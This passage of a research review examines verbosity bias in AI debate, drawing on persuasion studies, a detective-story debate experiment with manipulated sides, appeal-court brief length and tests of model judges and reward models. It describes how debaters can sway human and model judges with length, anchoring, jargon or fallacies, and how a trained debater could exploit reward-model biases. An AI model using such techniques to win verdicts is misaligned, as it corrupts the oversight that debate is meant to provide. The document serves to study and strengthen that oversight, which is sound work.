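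This is bad news for AI debate, which is meant for questions that judges can't easily assess. Organisers can motivate judges by paying them for correct verdicts, but Petty and Cacioppo write that even highly motivated people may have to rely on simple cues when they lack the ability to evaluate a message. A conscientious judge of a technical debate could be in this position. However, the debate should give the judge some of the missing ability, because each side has a reason to explain what is wrong with the other's argument.

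Studies that vary the number of arguments are weaker evidence of verbosity bias than the padded reviews are. Nine arguments contain more reasons than three, so someone who is more convinced by nine may be responding to content. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found this among people who expected to discuss the topic later and so had a reason to read carefully. Six arguments changed their opinions more than two did, but whether they liked the person making the arguments had no effect. The number of arguments doesn't always matter, either. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, a follow-up that again compared three arguments with nine, number had no significant overall effect on any measure. The arguments in that study were of moderate quality.

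Psychologists also disagree about whether there are two routes. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, argue that people use both cues and arguments as evidence and draw conclusions from them in the same way. On this view, someone who trusts a text because it is longer is reasoning from the premise that longer texts tend to be better. Whether they are right depends on whether that premise holds for the text they are reading.

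### When length stops tracking quality

A rewriter can make length a poor guide to which argument is right. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that in debates between human experts the side that writes more is right 60% of the time. A judge who can't follow the arguments does better by choosing the longer one than by guessing. Then suppose a rewriter determines which argument is longer, for reasons unrelated to which is right. A judge who still chooses the longer one is right only half the time. If the rewriter tends to make the wrong argument longer, the judge does worse than chance.

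The judge would have little chance to discover that length had become a less reliable cue. People learn that length is useful from texts whose authors had to work on every extra sentence, but a language model can add 500 words with almost no effort from the author. Models also tend to shorten long texts and lengthen short ones, so if one expert wrote 600 careful words and the other wrote 100 hasty ones, the rewritten versions will hide some of the difference in effort.

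The NeurIPS trial likewise added words after the reviewer had finished, so the extra length did not reflect the reviewer's effort. Trusting longer reviews might serve evaluators well in their ordinary work, but here it led them to overrate the padded ones. Debate organisers should therefore worry about length even if judges are behaving sensibly. Telling judges that longer arguments are not always better might help, but they would need to know how much of the length came from the rewriter.

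These experiments all used large differences in length. The longer texts were about twice as long as the shorter ones in the study by Wood and colleagues, nearly three times as long in the NeurIPS trial, and roughly three to four times as long in the study by Steyvers and colleagues. A good rewriter with a strict prompt would usually create a much smaller difference, perhaps 10 words in a 200-word argument. People may not notice a difference that small, and none of these studies tested one.

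## Debates and court cases in which one side argues at greater length

Unlike people who rate a single text, a debate judge reads two and chooses between them. The comparison could weaken the effect of length, because the side with the shorter case can point out that its opponent's extra material proves little. It could also strengthen the effect by making the difference in length easier to notice. Liu and colleagues appear to have run the only experiment that gave one side of an AI debate a longer case and recorded people's verdicts. The next closest evidence comes from appeal courts, where both sides file written arguments and researchers can count the words.

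### Detective stories with one side regenerated

Liu and colleagues built their debates from four short detective stories: a missing quarterback, a stolen diamond necklace, a stolen briefcase and a stolen school trophy. In each debate, one AI system accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges read the debate but not the story.

Each side spoke three times. It first retold the facts, then argued that its suspect was guilty, then rebutted the other side. Liu and colleagues generated one ordinary debate per story as a baseline. They then made altered versions in which one side used a technique meant to exploit a bias:

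- **Anchoring:** the side keeps returning to one fact from the opening.
- **Fallacies:** it uses flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options.
- **Jargon:** it describes ordinary evidence in legal or technical language.
- **Verbosity:** it makes a longer case.

Each story had one baseline debate and 16 altered debates (four techniques, two sides and two versions of each), which made 68 debates across all the stories. In each altered debate, Liu and colleagues regenerated only the manipulated side's argument and rebuttal, and kept both openings and everything the other side said. Any difference in verdicts between versions of a story should therefore come from the regenerated turns or from chance.

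Keeping the other side's words fixed also meant that side never answered the new material. In a real debate, an opponent could attack a weak addition, so the experiment may overstate what a debater gains by adding one. The experiment more closely resembles AI rewriting, which changes the arguments after the debaters have finished.

Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people online and gave each one debate to judge, with a small bonus for identifying the culprit. They excluded 31 who read implausibly fast or couldn't say what the story was about, which left 369 judges.

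To measure the effect, they fitted a logistic model of the chance that a judge sides with the first speaker, called side A:

log-odds of choosing A = α + βX

X is 1 if side A used the technique, −1 if side B used it, and 0 in a baseline debate. A positive β means that verdicts moved towards the side using the technique. The shift in percentage points is half the difference between the predicted share choosing A when A used the technique and the predicted share choosing A when B used it. Across all four techniques, the shift was 8.6 points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 (p = .002).

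This 8.6-point average combines a 21-point gain for side B when it used a technique with a 4-point loss for side A when side A used one. In the baseline debates, 70.8% of judges chose side A. That share was 66.9% when side A used a technique and 49.7% when side B did. Only 72 judges read a baseline debate, so 70.8% may be too high by chance, and the fitted model's estimate is 61%. Side B, which spoke second, may also have benefited more because judges read its rebuttal last.

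### More reasons as well as more words

Verbosity had the largest estimated effect of the four techniques, but none of the four was statistically significant by itself.

| Technique | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% interval | p | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 | .209 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 | .315 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 | .401 |
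| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 | .401 |

The last column corrects for the greater chance of a false positive when running four tests. Liu and colleagues used Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by four, the next by three, and so on. They also found no sign that the four effects differed from one another (p = .956), so verbosity could easily be at the top of the table by chance.

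An 11-point shift would matter in practice. According to the model, about 72% of judges would choose side A when it had the longer case and about 49% when side B did. The difference in length was fairly small. In the template for the debates, the verbose argument had five sentences instead of three, and the verbose rebuttal had seven instead of five. Based on the minimum reading times that Liu and colleagues set, whole debates were roughly 610 to 830 words long. If the four extra sentences averaged 20 to 25 words, the length ratio was about 1.25. The experiments on single texts mostly used ratios of two or more.

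However, the extra sentences were elaboration, not padding. Liu and colleagues define verbosity as using more words than necessary to make the same overall argument, but they instructed the model to give the verbose side a second reason, with its own facts and an explanation of how those facts supported the accusation. In the example they gave the model, the baseline speaker accuses Daniel because muddy footprints connect him to the garden. The verbose speaker adds that someone broke the latch on the rear gate and that a witness saw Daniel near it, which is further evidence that a judge should consider.

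One judge's explanation of a verdict on the necklace story illustrates the problem. One side accuses Fiona, whose high heels may have left marks in the bedroom carpet, and the other, which was the verbose side in this debate, accuses a colonel. The judge chose the verbose side because the colonel's baggy suit had large pockets, which seemed a better clue than the marks. The pockets are the second of the reasons Liu and colleagues generated against the colonel, and only the verbose version should include them. The verdict was wrong, since Fiona was guilty, but the judge reached it by weighing evidence, and the explanation does not suggest that the word count mattered.

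Liu and colleagues had generated two reasons against each suspect, so the side that gave only one could have given a second. That was some reason for the judges to be cautious, but it is sensible to lean towards two reasons over one if you don't know, as they didn't, that another has been withheld. The result therefore can't show verbosity bias.

The experiment is more useful as a guide to what happens when a rewriter drops a reason. If both debaters give two reasons and the rewriter compresses one debater's argument to a single reason, the judge sees much the same imbalance as in the experiment. A shift of around 11 points is then a reasonable but very uncertain first guess at the effect.

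Liu and colleagues chose their debates in a way that probably makes the effects larger than usual. They showed every altered debate to six language models and compared each model's verdict with its verdict on the baseline. They kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. In the 16 verbosity debates that passed, between one and three of the six models switched. People read these debates in a randomised experiment, so the filter alone can't create an effect on them. But if people and models find similar things persuasive, the filter selects debates in which the technique works unusually well.

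Whether this matters depends on where the extra length comes from. A debater trained to win would select its most persuasive versions much as the filtering does, so the filtered debates may be a fair test of a manipulative debater. A rewriter that changes length by accident doesn't select for persuasion, so its effect should be smaller.

The debates were also hard to judge, and judges picked the real culprit only about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. A small influence changes more verdicts when people are undecided than when one side has clearly won.

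### How many judges the verbosity test needed

The experiment was too small to give a clear answer about verbosity alone. Liu and colleagues planned for five judges on each of the 16 verbosity debates, or 80 in total. After exclusions, they had 72. The number they needed can be calculated from their own test.

The test's chi-squared statistic was 3.76 for verbosity. Its square root, 1.94, is roughly the size of the effect divided by its standard error. A result is significant at the usual 5% level when this ratio is at least 1.96. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, a study needs an expected ratio of about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its expected value only 20% of the time. That ratio corresponds to a chi-squared of about 2.80², or 7.84.

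Chi-squared grows in proportion to the number of judges if the effect stays the same. The required number is therefore

n = 72 × 7.84 / 3.76 ≈ 150.

A separate calculation gives nearly the same answer. The model predicts 71.6% for one version and 49.3% for the other, and detecting a difference of that size takes about 72 judges per version, or 144 in total.

With the planned 80 judges, the chance of a significant result was about 53% even if the true effect was as large as the estimate. A result of p = .052 is therefore unsurprising whether or not verbosity persuades judges, and it is not evidence that length has no effect. Correcting for four tests lowers the significance threshold to .0125, which raises the number of judges needed to about 214.

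These figures assume a true effect of 11 points, and the filter gives some reason to expect a smaller effect in ordinary debates. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many judges, roughly 600. A test of real padding would probably need at least that many, since words without content should persuade fewer people than a second reason does.

### Noticing the technique

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed any biased style or reasoning and, if so, which side it came from. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate correctly named the side. These judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = .014).

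Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a technique may lead people to discount the argument. If so, organisers could warn judges about length and expect the warning to help. But judges answered the questions after giving their verdict, so the verdict could have influenced their answers. Someone who has just decided that side B is wrong may be more inclined to call side B biased. The judges who correctly named the biased side were also no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). This is weaker evidence against the suggestion than it seems, because the techniques helped the accuser of the real culprit as often as the accuser of the innocent suspect, so resisting them wouldn't necessarily make a judge more accurate.

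Many of the judges who reported bias may have been guessing. Of judges who read a baseline debate, in which neither side used any of the techniques, 49% still reported bias, compared with 61% for the verbosity debates. Verbosity was the easiest technique to recognise, but only 21% of judges correctly named both the longer side and the type of bias. Judges who said they were familiar with the technique in their debate were just as likely as other judges to side with the debater using it.

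### Speaking order

Speaking order may have mattered about as much as verbosity. Overall, judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Half of that gap is about 11 points, the same as the estimated shift for verbosity. The gap was wider in the baseline debates, at 75% against 32%.

Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order and say their design balanced it. The balance is incomplete, because each story appeared in only one order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the quarterback and necklace stories and second in the briefcase and trophy stories. With only two stories in each pair, the judges may simply have found one pair's arguments easier to follow.

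Some evidence still suggests that speaking order mattered. The stories come from a website where people read the full text and vote on each suspect. In the trophy story, the culprit received 1,161 guilty votes and the innocent rival 190. In the quarterback story, the votes were 1,463 and 289. Yet the judges who explained their verdicts were right 72% of the time about the quarterback story and 51% about the trophy story. The trophy story wasn't harder in itself, so either the order or the way the debaters told it must have made the difference. Separating the two would require running the same debates with the speakers swapped.

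### Debate experiments that hold length down

Other researchers who have tested debate usually limit length instead of varying it. To keep people's attention, Carro and colleagues told their debaters, which were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, to write no more than 100 words in each of three turns. Both sides wrote at the same time, and the researchers produced each debate in both orders, which avoids the problem with the detective stories.

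These short debates improved group accuracy as well as individual accuracy. Majority votes by small groups went from 43.1% correct before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62% to 63% among people in discussion groups. In another condition, people read a debate on one question and then answered a related question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% beforehand, but this difference was not statistically significant.

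In the study by Carro and colleagues, more confident judges were right more often. Among people who judged alone or in discussion groups, 61.3% were right after reading the debate, compared with 75% of the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. The detective-story judges were no more accurate when they were more confident, and fewer than half of the most confident ones were right. They were also slightly more likely to have chosen the manipulated side with each extra point of confidence, though this result was barely significant (p = .048). Techniques that make people surer of an answer could make confidence useless for identifying reliable verdicts, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this happened.

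Carro and colleagues had no group that read longer or unequal arguments, so their experiments can't show what the word limit contributed to their better results. The subject matter could also explain those results. Their debates were about real scientific developments, which some judges would have known something about, while the detective stories were fiction and the judges knew only what the debaters told them.

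Earlier experiments have the same gap. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) capped the words in each argument, including quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) applied a strict word filter with a target of 100 words to reduce verbosity bias in the judge. These precautions are sensible, but they remove most of the variation that would show how much length matters. Some variation must remain within the limits. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have both released their data, so other researchers could check whether the slightly longer side won more often than it should have.

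### Longer briefs in appeal courts

Lawyers' written arguments, called briefs, vary much more in length. In an appeal, the appellant asks a higher court to overturn a ruling and the appellee defends it. In *"Too Many Notes"?*, Sisk and Heise (2015) studied civil appeals to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit between 2010 and 2013. They counted the words in each side's opening brief and recorded whether each judge voted to affirm the ruling or to reverse it at least in part.

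Judges voted for the appellant 34% of the time overall. Appellants whose briefs were shorter than 3,000 words always lost. Those who wrote between 10,001 and 11,000 words won nearly 55% of the votes, and those who wrote between 12,001 and 14,000 words, close to the legal maximum, won around 45%. The link between length and success persisted after Sisk and Heise controlled for the type of case, the stage at which the lower court had decided it, the kinds of parties, the lawyers' experience, and whether the court heard oral argument or published its opinion (p < .01). The length of the appellee's brief made no significant difference in the main analysis, but among published decisions, which tend to be more important, longer appellee briefs were also associated with success.

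Sisk and Heise analysed 816 votes, but these came from fewer than 300 appeals. Three judges normally decide each appeal after reading the same briefs, and they often agree. Sisk and Heise adjusted their margins of error for judges who appear several times in the data, but not for votes on the same appeal, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value suggests.

The averages also don't show that the side with more words wins.

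| Average length in words | Votes to reverse (appellant wins) | Votes to affirm (appellee wins) |
|---|---|---|
| Appellant's brief | 10,355 | 8,776 |
| Appellee's brief | 10,491 | 9,752 |
| Appellant's average divided by appellee's | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Winning appellants wrote 18% more than losing appellants, but slightly less than the appellees they beat. Appellees wrote more in the appeals they lost than in those they won, although the extra words should have helped them if judges simply favoured the longer brief.

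A better explanation is that complex cases lead to both long briefs and reversals. Sisk and Heise suggest this, and call it absurd to think that length itself wins appeals. In a complicated case, the lower court has more chances to make a mistake, the appellant's lawyer needs space to explain the mistake, and the appellee needs space to reply. An appellant with a hopeless appeal on a simple point files a short brief and loses quickly.

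Suppose that appellants win 50% of complex appeals and 20% of simple ones, and that their lawyers write 11,000 words for a complex appeal and 8,000 for a simple one. The longer briefs will win two and a half times as often, even if no judge cares about length. A researcher could correct for this by comparing only appeals of equal complexity, but complexity is hard to measure. Sisk and Heise used oral argument and publication as rough signs of it. Adjusting for oral argument creates another problem, because judges decide whether to hold it after the briefs arrive. If a long brief persuades them to hold it, the adjustment removes part of the effect being studied.

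*Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (Samaha, Heise and Sisk, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers and a third colleague, added appeals from the Second and Eighth Circuits and measured the complexity of the original trial and each side's resources on appeal. The researchers again found no evidence that short briefs persuade judges more. They call the evidence for long appellant briefs "provocative", and think that any real link lies mainly among the longest ones. They also warn that their results vary between courts, and that long briefs may still be a sign of a weak lower-court ruling, because they couldn't measure the strength of rulings directly.

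Samaha and colleagues found that judges may have been more likely to uphold rulings in appeals from more complicated trials. They also report from earlier work that appellants who raised more issues did worse, while those with longer briefs did better. Perhaps lawyers who have found a serious mistake can write more about it, and those who haven't list many issues instead. The link between length and success probably depends on whether the ruling is vulnerable, and complexity is only a rough guide to that.

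Research on the US Supreme Court reaches a similar result but has the same weakness. *What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing*, a review of statistical studies, reports that the side with more and longer briefs is more likely to win, counting briefs from outside groups that support it. The review also finds that a side benefits when its briefs overlap in content, although the Court's rules discourage repetition. This benefit may not be a reward for padding, because when several organisations make the same point independently, the justices learn that many people take it seriously. They would not learn this from an AI rewriter repeating one debater's point three times.

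### Judges who say they dislike long briefs

Sisk and Heise found that longer briefs were associated with winning in the Ninth Circuit, although appeal judges say that long briefs do harm. Alex Kozinski, a former chief judge of that court, wrote that "when judges see a lot of words they immediately think: LOSER, LOSER". Sisk and Heise quote him alongside other judges who ask lawyers to be brief.

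The judges may still be right, because they are presumably thinking of what would happen if a lawyer argued the same case in fewer words, whereas the studies compare different cases. A lawyer with a strong, complicated appeal could do better than average with 12,000 words and better still after cutting 2,000 words of repetition. Sisk and Heise take much the same view, and advise lawyers to be complete without being wordy.

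Judges can also be wrong about what sways them. They will remember the tedious briefs but may not notice when a thorough one gives them confidence in its author. Votes in real appeals can't show whether length sways judges, because nobody has randomly given some judges a padded version of a brief, as researchers have done with peer reviews. Even proof that judges prefer longer briefs wouldn't show that they were making mistakes, since an appeal has no known correct outcome to compare with their decision.

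Lawyers also consider the strength of their case when deciding how much to write, whereas a rewriter changes length for other reasons. We can therefore learn little from the court studies about how much a difference in length would distort an AI debate.

A court case suggests one way extra length could backfire. Above the Law's *Is the Kozinski Solution to the Problem of Overlong Briefs Gaining Traction* (2016) recounts that Judge Kozinski objected in 2016 when his court allowed a state to file a brief over the limit, and announced that he would not read the excess. Few judges would say so openly, but a person paid a few dollars to judge a debate may also stop reading closely before the end. If a rewriter puts a debater's best reason in the last paragraph of a long argument, the judge might never weigh it.

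## Model judges and longer arguments

Many language models favour longer text when they act as judges, often more strongly than people do. Others show no clear preference or favour shorter text, and results for the same model can vary widely between tests.

This matters because models often judge in place of people. Irving and colleagues suggested letting a model that predicts verdicts decide most debates during training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), weaker models judge stronger debaters, and the paper lists verbosity bias among the faults that could affect these judges. Models can also determine what human judges read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debaters produced 16 drafts of each argument and OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo picked the most persuasive. Liu and colleagues screened their detective debates with six models before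 showing them to people.

Even a weak preference for length affects this kind of selection. The best of 16 drafts typically scores about 1.8 standard deviations above the average. If scores and length have a correlation of 0.3, the chosen draft will be about half a standard deviation longer than average, or roughly 10 words if the standard deviation is about 20 words. This lengthens both sides' arguments, so it needn't make one side's longer than the other's. The greater risk comes from using a model judge to check whether a rewriter is fair. If people respond to length and the model doesn't, the rewriter could pass the check and still sway human verdicts.

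According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), Saito and colleagues found in 2023 that model judges favour longer answers more than people do. The 2026 paper illustrates the bias with a judge that rejects "3.8 > 3.11" in favour of a wordier answer claiming the opposite. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also reported strong biases in its model judges, and its word limits were partly a response to verbosity bias. Even with those limits, model judges were less accurate than human judges, choosing correctly in 76% of debates compared with 88%.

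### Padded answers and shortened ones

One way to test for verbosity bias is to show a judge two versions of the same answer, one of them padded. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, did this with 50 questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each question, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version averaging 178 words, about 2.8 times as long. The expanded versions added detail but no new facts, so a fair judge should call each pair a tie.

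Soumik gave each judge a signed score:

b = (share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer) − (share in which it chose the shorter one)

A judge scores +1 if it always chooses the longer answer, −1 if it always chooses the shorter one, and 0 if it calls every pair a tie.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Combined prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
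| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With the ordinary prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3-70B clearly favoured padding and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did not. According to one summary passage in the paper, all five judges preferred shorter text, but these scores contradict that.

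The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak. A score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. If it called few ties, the standard error would be about 0.14, so a judge with no preference could easily get this score. Llama's margin of 22 pairs is too large to plausibly be chance, and so is the gap between the two models. The test pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of them the intended expansion was shorter than the original. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, but the longer answer in them was the original.

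A judge might also choose longer answers because they seem more complete. To check whether the models could recognise completeness, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each one off at the end of a sentence, about 40% of the way through. With the ordinary prompt, Llama preferred the complete version 88% of the time, and the other four judges did so at least 96% of the time.

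This is good news about Claude and GPT-4o, which did not favor padded arguments but did detect missing content. A debate judge should do both, since a rewriter can pad one argument or cut reasons from the other. The result is weaker evidence about Llama and the two Gemini models, because a judge that always chose the longer text would also detect the missing content.

Soumik also tried prompts meant to reduce bias. The step-by-step prompt asked the judge to analyse the answers before choosing. The combined prompt added scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. With the combined prompt, Soumik also ran each comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders, and counted disagreement as a tie. These prompts mostly strengthened the preference for length. The average score rose from +0.18 to +0.30 with the step-by-step prompt and +0.33 with the combined one.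 Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell, and only with the combined prompt.

Asking about completeness and depth may lead a judge to reward text that looks thorough. The prompts may also make judges call fewer ties. On a separate set of answers that people had compared, step-by-step analysis cut Claude's ties from 24% of verdicts to 4%. But it raised GPT-4o's from 4% to 11%, so a drop in ties probably doesn't explain why GPT-4o began to favour longer answers.

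On the same answers, the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58% to 69.5%. A prompt can therefore make a model agree with people more often overall and still make it favour padding more. Teams that choose a prompt by how often the model agrees with people should separately test how the prompt affects the model's preference for length.

Four of the five judges also strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. All of these except Llama favoured formatting more strongly than padding. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. Two readers are too few to establish what people in general prefer, but the difference is large. Argument standardisation could therefore help a model judge even if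 it left the lengths unequal, provided it gave both arguments the same formatting.

### Models and people judging the same answers

For AI debate, it also matters whether a model's preference for length matches that of the people it replaces. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *PRIMEAPE*. Human annotators judged 2,205 pairs of AI answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve models then judged the same pairs in both orders.

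After an adjustment for ties, people preferred the longer answer 60.2% of the time and the models 64.9%. Ten of the twelve models favoured length more than people did, and the other two were small models that often failed to give a usable verdict. The table shows the gap in this preference, in percentage points, between people and seven of those ten models.

| Judge | All languages and criteria | English only | Truthfulness only |
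|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | +14.5 | +12.3 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +9.9 | +10.8 | +9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 | +11.1 | +7.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | +9.4 | +9.4 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | −4.4 | +3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | +4.8 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 | +3.3 | +3.5 |

The truthfulness column is the most relevant to debate, where the judge must decide which answer is right. In close cases, where people called a tie but a model did not, the model chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time.

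Whether models or people favour longer answers more strongly can depend on the language. GPT-5 favoured longer answers less than people did in English but 12.4 points more in Spanish. In Hindi, people chose the longer answer 77% of the time, slightly more often than the models. With only 15 annotators across seven languages, some of this variation may reflect individual taste. Still, a team that tested GPT-5 only in English would misjudge how it compares with people in other languages.

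These results seem to conflict with Soumik's, possibly because the two studies used different kinds of pairs. In Soumik's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 gave padding no credit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the judges that favoured it most. Here, Claude favoured longer answers noticeably more than people did, while Gemini's preference was close to people's. Mikhailov and colleagues used answers from different models, so the longer answer often had more content. Claude could ignore padding and still give more credit than people do for extra detail. Soumik's test is therefore a better guide to what happens when a rewriter adds empty words, and the comparison with people is a better guide when one argument contains more information.

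### What the extra words look like

The kind of padding also matters. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers with equal content. When they lengthened one answer with authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information, the model chose it every time. When they used obvious filler, the model marked it down. The model seems to have responded to the appearance of substance rather than to word count. This resembles the padded peer reviews at NeurIPS, where the extra text may have made the reviewer look careful. A rewriter that aims for a formal, reasoned style is more likely to add authoritative-sounding padding than obvious filler.

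Xu and colleagues also explain why ordinary verdicts can't reveal how much a judge likes padding. Leaving aside the order of the answers, their model of a judge is

log-odds of choosing A over B = (q<sub>A</sub> − q<sub>B</sub>) + c(v<sub>A</sub> − v<sub>B</sub>).

The statistical model scores each answer by its quality and adds the judge's preference for padding if the answer is padded. Raising the assumed quality of every padded answer by 1 and lowering the preference by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. The verdicts therefore can't show whether the padded answers are better or the judge likes padding, and collecting 26 times as many verdicts didn't help. Comparing a padded and a plain version of the same answer solves this, because the two quality terms cancel and only the preference for padding remains.

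Studies that only relate length to scores can't separate a judge's preference for length from differences in quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), model judges ranked medical answers 1.31 places better for each doubling in length, but the longer answers may have been more useful. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that GPT-5, as the judge, did not give longer customer-service replies higher scores. GPT-5 may have no preference for length, or it may prefer longer replies but have scored these lower for being worse, so that the two effects cancelled out.

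To compare judges, Xu and colleagues built answers from known true and false statements and added the authoritative clauses to some of them. They then estimated how much each of fifteen models preferred the padding. The size of the estimates depends partly on a statistical assumption, so they are best used to rank the judges. Llama 3.1-8B had the highest estimate, at +1.78. Lower down were GPT-4o-mini at +0.98, GPT-5.1 at +0.14 and Claude Opus 4.8 at +0.05. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the plainer answers, at −0.50. The lowest estimate, −0.98, came from a small coding model that was too poor a judge for its preference to matter much.

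The preference made some judges less accurate. Each set of 30 answers contained five that were entirely correct. On average, Llama 3.1-8B's verdicts ranked only half of those five at the top, whereas most of the stronger models' verdicts ranked all five there. Xu and colleagues conclude that padding mainly affects cheap judges, but the estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 rests on a single set of answers. More capable judges also aren't always less susceptible. In Soumik's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured padding more than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. The fifteen models date from July 2026 or earlier, so newer ones need their own tests.

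A model judge can show little length bias in one test and much more in another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured verbosity bias in 21 judges, and the highest score was only 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. Yet GPT-4o-mini chose the authoritative padding every time in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, and it exceeded people's preference for length by more than any other judge in the study by Mikhailov and colleagues. According to *Reliability without Validity*, its result may not generalise, because it used only one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length.

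### Reward models that mark down long answers

A reward model scores answers during training so that people don't have to score each one. A debater trained on those scores will tend to adopt whatever length the model rewards. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that length affected the scores from all five, sometimes lowering them for longer answers.

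The researchers used grade-school math problems, which have clear right and wrong answers. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution and one incorrect one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. They then had the model make the correct solutions more verbose, which raised their average to 477 words. A reward model that scored solutions only on correctness would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often in its short and long forms.

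The oldest of the five did no better than chance when the solutions were of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that one was much longer. Several newer reward models did worse when the correct solution was the verbose one, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. Their developers had selected training data to remove the usual preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think this may have overcorrected. In effect, these models favored information density (distinct facts and reasons per word) over correctness. When the researchers removed the part of the models' internal activity associated with verbosity, the gaps shrank without a loss of accuracy, which suggests that length itself was at least partly responsible.

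A debater trained with such a reward model might learn to leave out steps that a human judge needs. However, the experiment lengthened complete solutions that gained little from extra words, so it doesn't show how these reward models would treat an argument made longer by new reasons.

### Models judging debates

Length can also affect how well a model judges arguments without making it favour the longer ones. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) had four models rank the arguments in 19 online debates of about 13 arguments each. They compared these rankings with those from a formal method, which gives every argument the same initial strength, then raises that strength for each supporting argument and lowers it for each attacking one. Stronger supporters and attackers count for more.

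With a plain prompt, the models' rankings correlated with the formal ones at 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, but at only 0.11 for the third quarter and 0.24 for the longest. Sanayei and colleagues call this length bias, but the correlation measures agreement with the formal rankings, not a preference for long or short arguments. When the prompt included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.69 at every length. In Soumik's experiment, however, step-by-step reasoning tended to increase the preference for padding, so a prompt that improves agreement with formal rankings may also strengthen that preference.

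The formal method is an imperfect standard because it uses only the pattern of support and attack between arguments, not how convincing each one is. A model could therefore score lower for giving an argument credit for good evidence. Even so, the result suggests that rewriting could make a model judge less reliable by lengthening both sides equally, which the length ratio would not show.

The closest evidence on whether models favour the longer side of a debate comes from the six models that screened the detective stories for Liu and colleagues. Each model could have switched to the verbose side in only eight of the sixteen verbosity debates, since it already favoured that side in the other eight. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched in seven of its eight, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, though Gemini 3.1 Pro stuck with the wrong suspect in two of the four stories.

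Across the six models, judgments shifted towards the verbose side by about 26 percentage points, calculated in the same way as the 11-point estimate for people. This doesn't show that models are more easily swayed than people, because the screening guaranteed a shift among the models by rejecting any debate that moved none of them towards the manipulated side. Some of the switches may also have been random, and the verbose side had an extra reason as well as extra words.

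Liu and colleagues planned to test whether people and models judged the debates differently, but left that analysis out. A fair comparison would need debates that no model had screened, with the same arguments at several lengths. Without running that comparison on the model they intend to use, researchers can't assume that it prefers longer arguments as much as human judges do, or at all.

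## How a length gap becomes a changed verdict

A length gap is most likely to change the verdict in a close debate. A simple formula shows how close the debate has to be, and why adding judges can make the result worse.

### A model of one judge

Suppose that

log-odds of choosing A = (m<sub>A</sub> − m<sub>B</sub>) + k × ln(L<sub>A</sub> / L<sub>B</sub>).

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so an 80% chance has odds of 4. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, about 1.39 in this case. An even chance has log-odds of 0.

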